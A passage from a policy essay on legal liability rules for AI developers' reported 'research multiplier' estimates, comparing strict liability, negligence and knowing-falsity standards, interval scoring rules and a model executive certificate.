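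American law required manufacturers to report evidence of harm to the government, but for most chemicals it did not require them to look for it. Only about 17% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. The law did require companies to test pesticides and drugs, and officials had enough data to at least partly assess 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, compared with about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Pesticides and drugs differ from other chemicals in many ways, but the gap is so large that the duty to test probably explains much of it.

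The comparison with a multiplier is imperfect because these companies feared liability for harm, not for false statements. It still suggests that a duty to report can give a regulator very little information if there is no duty to measure. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should make corporations investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know.

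If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, people can reduce their risk of liability by avoiding the facts. Parameswaran notes that many commentators fear this effect and therefore prefer strict liability. The doctrine of willful blindness helps only in the stronger cases of deliberate avoidance.

Hamdani argues in *Mens rea and the cost of ignorance* that strict liability is most useful where people lose almost nothing by not knowing, because people who would lose enough will inform themselves despite the legal advantage of ignorance. A shop that sells alcohol, for example, loses nothing by failing to ask a customer's age. An AI developer needs to know where its computing power goes because computing power is expensive, but it can run its business without knowing how fast it would have progressed without AI.

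| The law's duty | Strict liability | Liability only for knowing falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the developer has measured | The developer can avoid fines for error by not measuring | Honest studies are safe, but not measuring still avoids unwelcome results |
| Measure and report | A better study lowers the risk of a fine, if officials can learn the truth | A cheap study is enough, and knowing little is safer than knowing a lot |

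By Hamdani's reasoning, strict liability would be most useful for the multiplier, because a developer loses little by not knowing it. But the developer can't look up the multiplier the way a shop can check a customer's age on a card. Anyone can check whether the developer ran a required study, so a legislature could get most of the benefit by making the developer strictly liable for not running it, rather than for getting the answer wrong.

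### The best case for strict liability

Strict liability would make cases quicker, because a regulator would not have to find out what the director believed or whether the director had spoken to the team that got 3.0. Nobody would gain by destroying emails or keeping executives uninformed. Developers also could not avoid liability by reporting a defensible figure that they did not believe.

Strict liability might also produce better estimates than a negligence rule. Under negligence, a court can only ask whether the developer took the precautions the court knows about. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including ones no judge or regulator has thought of. In the standard economic model of accidents, a company that must always pay for the harm it causes chooses the level of care that minimizes the total cost of care and accidents. The developer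 knows its own research better than anyone, so it seems sensible to give it the incentive and let it choose the method.

This works if spending more on measurement makes a penalty noticeably less likely. If the true value were known and an estimate more than 10% off drew a $1 million fine, halving the uncertainty would cut the chance of a fine from 74% to 51%. The director should then be willing to pay up to about $230,000 a quarter for the better study.

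But officials may never learn the true value. They would have to compare the 2.0 with a later study, which has errors of its own. If that study is as uncertain as the director's, halving the director's uncertainty cuts the chance of a fine only from 82% to 77%, so the better study is worth about $50,000 to the developer. The developer would do better to find out which method the officials plan to use and copy it, including its mistakes.

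Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability would lead companies to learn the right amount about their products' risks. In a related criticism, Wagner argued that Shavell had wrongly assumed that the people suing could get their evidence from sources other than the company. Strict liability pushes a company to be accurate only if someone can show that it was wrong, and with a multiplier, showing this may depend largely on the company's own records.

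Polinsky and Shavell also found that, under strict liability for injuries, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Customers who know they will be compensated for any harm do not need to know the risk, and the price of the product reflects it anyway. But a fine for a wrong multiplier compensates nobody for a safety failure, so the regulator would still need the information.

The case for strict liability is therefore strong for facts that officials can check later and weak for the multiplier itself.

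### Rules that keep some of the pressure

If the law prescribed a formula for calculating the multiplier from specified logs, the multiplier would be closer to a checkable fact. An inspector could repeat the calculation, so strict liability for a wrong result would be no harsher than a penalty for an arithmetic error. The developer would no longer gain by shading the number. But the developer might know that the formula missed something important, so the law should also require the developer's own best estimate and penalize the developer only for lying about that estimate.

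Wagner's proposed reform for chemicals distinguishes unavoidable ignorance from ignorance a company could have prevented. No one could run the ideal experiment on humans, for example, but a manufacturer could easily have run a basic laboratory test. If a manufacturer did not do minimal testing, courts would presume that its product caused the injury. A manufacturer that completed a full set of tests and found the product safe would be immune from these suits. Companies would get five to ten years to prepare.

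A multiplier law could use the same division. A developer largely cannot know what it would have achieved without AI, but it can time tasks and keep logs. Officials could assume a high multiplier if the developer failed to do the required study, but they could not penalize a developer that did the study properly just because the answer later changed. This protection should cover only the estimate, because a developer with an accurate multiplier may still be running its models dangerously. ARI likewise says that passing an examination should never give a developer immunity under otherwise applicable law.

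Strict liability for records would support such a rule. Wagner describes a 1988 Missouri case, *Elam v. Alcolac*, in which a manufacturing plant released toxic chemicals for about eight years without recording what they were or how much escaped. The company had agreed to install monitors but never did. The plaintiffs could not prove how much of any chemical they had taken in, but the court ruled for them because Alcolac's conduct had made that proof impossible. Likewise, a developer that lost its logs should not benefit because the regulator cannot check its figures.

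If the law required a 90% interval, officials would see the uncertainty and could work out the chance that the multiplier was above 2.5. An honest developer's interval will miss the true value one time in ten, so the law should not punish a single miss, but it could count misses over a long period. Over 20 quarterly filings, an honest developer has about a 4% chance of missing five or more times. A developer that kept reporting ranges like 1.5 to 2.6 as 90% intervals, when its own evidence gave them only a 60% chance of containing the true value, would have about a 95% chance of missing that often.

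Twenty quarterly filings take five years, which is a long time in AI. The errors would also be related, because a developer that overestimated its multiplier in March would probably do so again in June using the same method. Counting misses also does little to catch developers that pad their ranges. A developer that always filed 0.9 to 4.4 would almost never miss, but an honest developer would also have a 12% chance of no misses in 20 quarters.

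### Scoring a series of intervals

Statisticians have a way to penalize both overconfidence and padding. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe an interval score in which lower is better. Take an interval from l to u that is supposed to contain the true value x with probability 1 − α. Its score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l,

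(u − l) + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u,

and just the width, u − l, if x is inside.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. The director's interval of 1.2 to 3.3 scores 2.1, its width, if the true value is 3.0. If the true value is 4.0, the interval misses by 0.7 and scores 2.1 + 20 × 0.7, or 16.1.

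A developer minimizes its expected score by reporting its honest interval. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 times as much if the true value is higher. The two effects balance when the chance of a higher value is one in twenty, and the same argument applies at the lower end. The calculation is the same as for shading, except that the rule-maker has set the penalties so that honest reporting gives the best expected score.

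| Interval filed | Width | Expected score, given the director's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| 1.2 to 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 to 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

For this to work, the parties have to agree on what the multiplier means, and someone has to supply a value for x. They also need many filings, because an honest developer can score badly after one unlucky quarter. Scoring on a log scale would be fairer, since a developer with a high multiplier will naturally have a wider interval.

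The value of x is the hardest to get. If officials score the interval against a later study that is as uncertain as the director's, the director should predict that study's result rather than the true value. The best interval is then about 1.0 to 4.1, nearly as wide as the padded one.

A regulator could partly avoid this by scoring something it can observe. For example, the developer could file an interval for the result of a randomized trial before an outside evaluator runs it on a sample of research tasks. If the developer's intervals for such trials often missed, the regulator would have good reason to distrust its interval for the whole company. A good record would be weaker evidence, because a developer can be well calibrated about timed tasks and still be badly wrong about what the company would have done without AI.

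The score would be a poor basis for large fines. A company that faced ruin after one bad miss would care more about avoiding misses than about its average score, and would again report intervals that are too wide. Officials could instead use the scores to decide how often to inspect each developer and how much to rely on its estimates.

### A model certificate

A certificate cannot create a duty to measure, so the statute would have to require a study each quarter. A named executive could then sign something like this:

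1. The attached records of computing power, staff time and timed tasks are complete and accurate.
2. We followed the regulator's published method, except where the attachment describes a departure and the reason for it.
3. Our best estimate of the AI research multiplier is 2.0, and we see a 90% chance that the true value is between 1.2 and 3.3. These figures are our honest view.
4. I asked the people responsible for research, planning and investor relations for their estimates. The attachment lists every estimate for this quarter that we have used in a decision or given to anyone outside the company.
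5. If we revise our best estimate by more than 25%, we will file the new one within four business days.
6. A later estimate that differs from ours does not by itself make this certificate false.

Clause 1 covers recorded facts, so strict liability is reasonable for it. Fines for innocent mistakes should be small, and a developer that promptly corrects its mistake should pay nothing. The penalty for a deliberate false entry should be much larger.

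Clause 2 would make a developer liable for negligence. This would stop two managers from guessing 2.0 and calling it an estimate, but would let the developer depart from an outdated method. The developer would have to describe each departure, so officials could recalculate the figure without it.

Under clause 3, the company would be liable only if it knew the figures were not its honest view. The words "best estimate" bar it from filing the lowest of five results, and the interval makes it harder to skew the figure unnoticed.

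Clause 4 addresses cases where a director never hears about another team's figure. Like the water-permit certificate, it requires the signer to ask, and a signer who did not ask carefully would be negligent. The clause excludes the 3.0 in one engineer's spreadsheet unless the company used it, but includes anything the company told investors. A developer therefore could not quietly give investors 1.5 and the regulator 2.6.

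The time limit in clause 5 starts when the developer adopts a new estimate, not when its research speeds up, because nobody could date the speed-up to within four days. A developer might delay adopting an unwelcome estimate. Clause 4 limits this, since a new estimate used in any plan would go on the next quarter's list.

Clause 6 protects the director if a better study gives 3.0 a year later. The statute should provide the same protection, because a company cannot grant itself immunity through its own form. The study could still be evidence against the director if, for example, the researchers had reached 3.0 before the filing and someone had asked them to wait.
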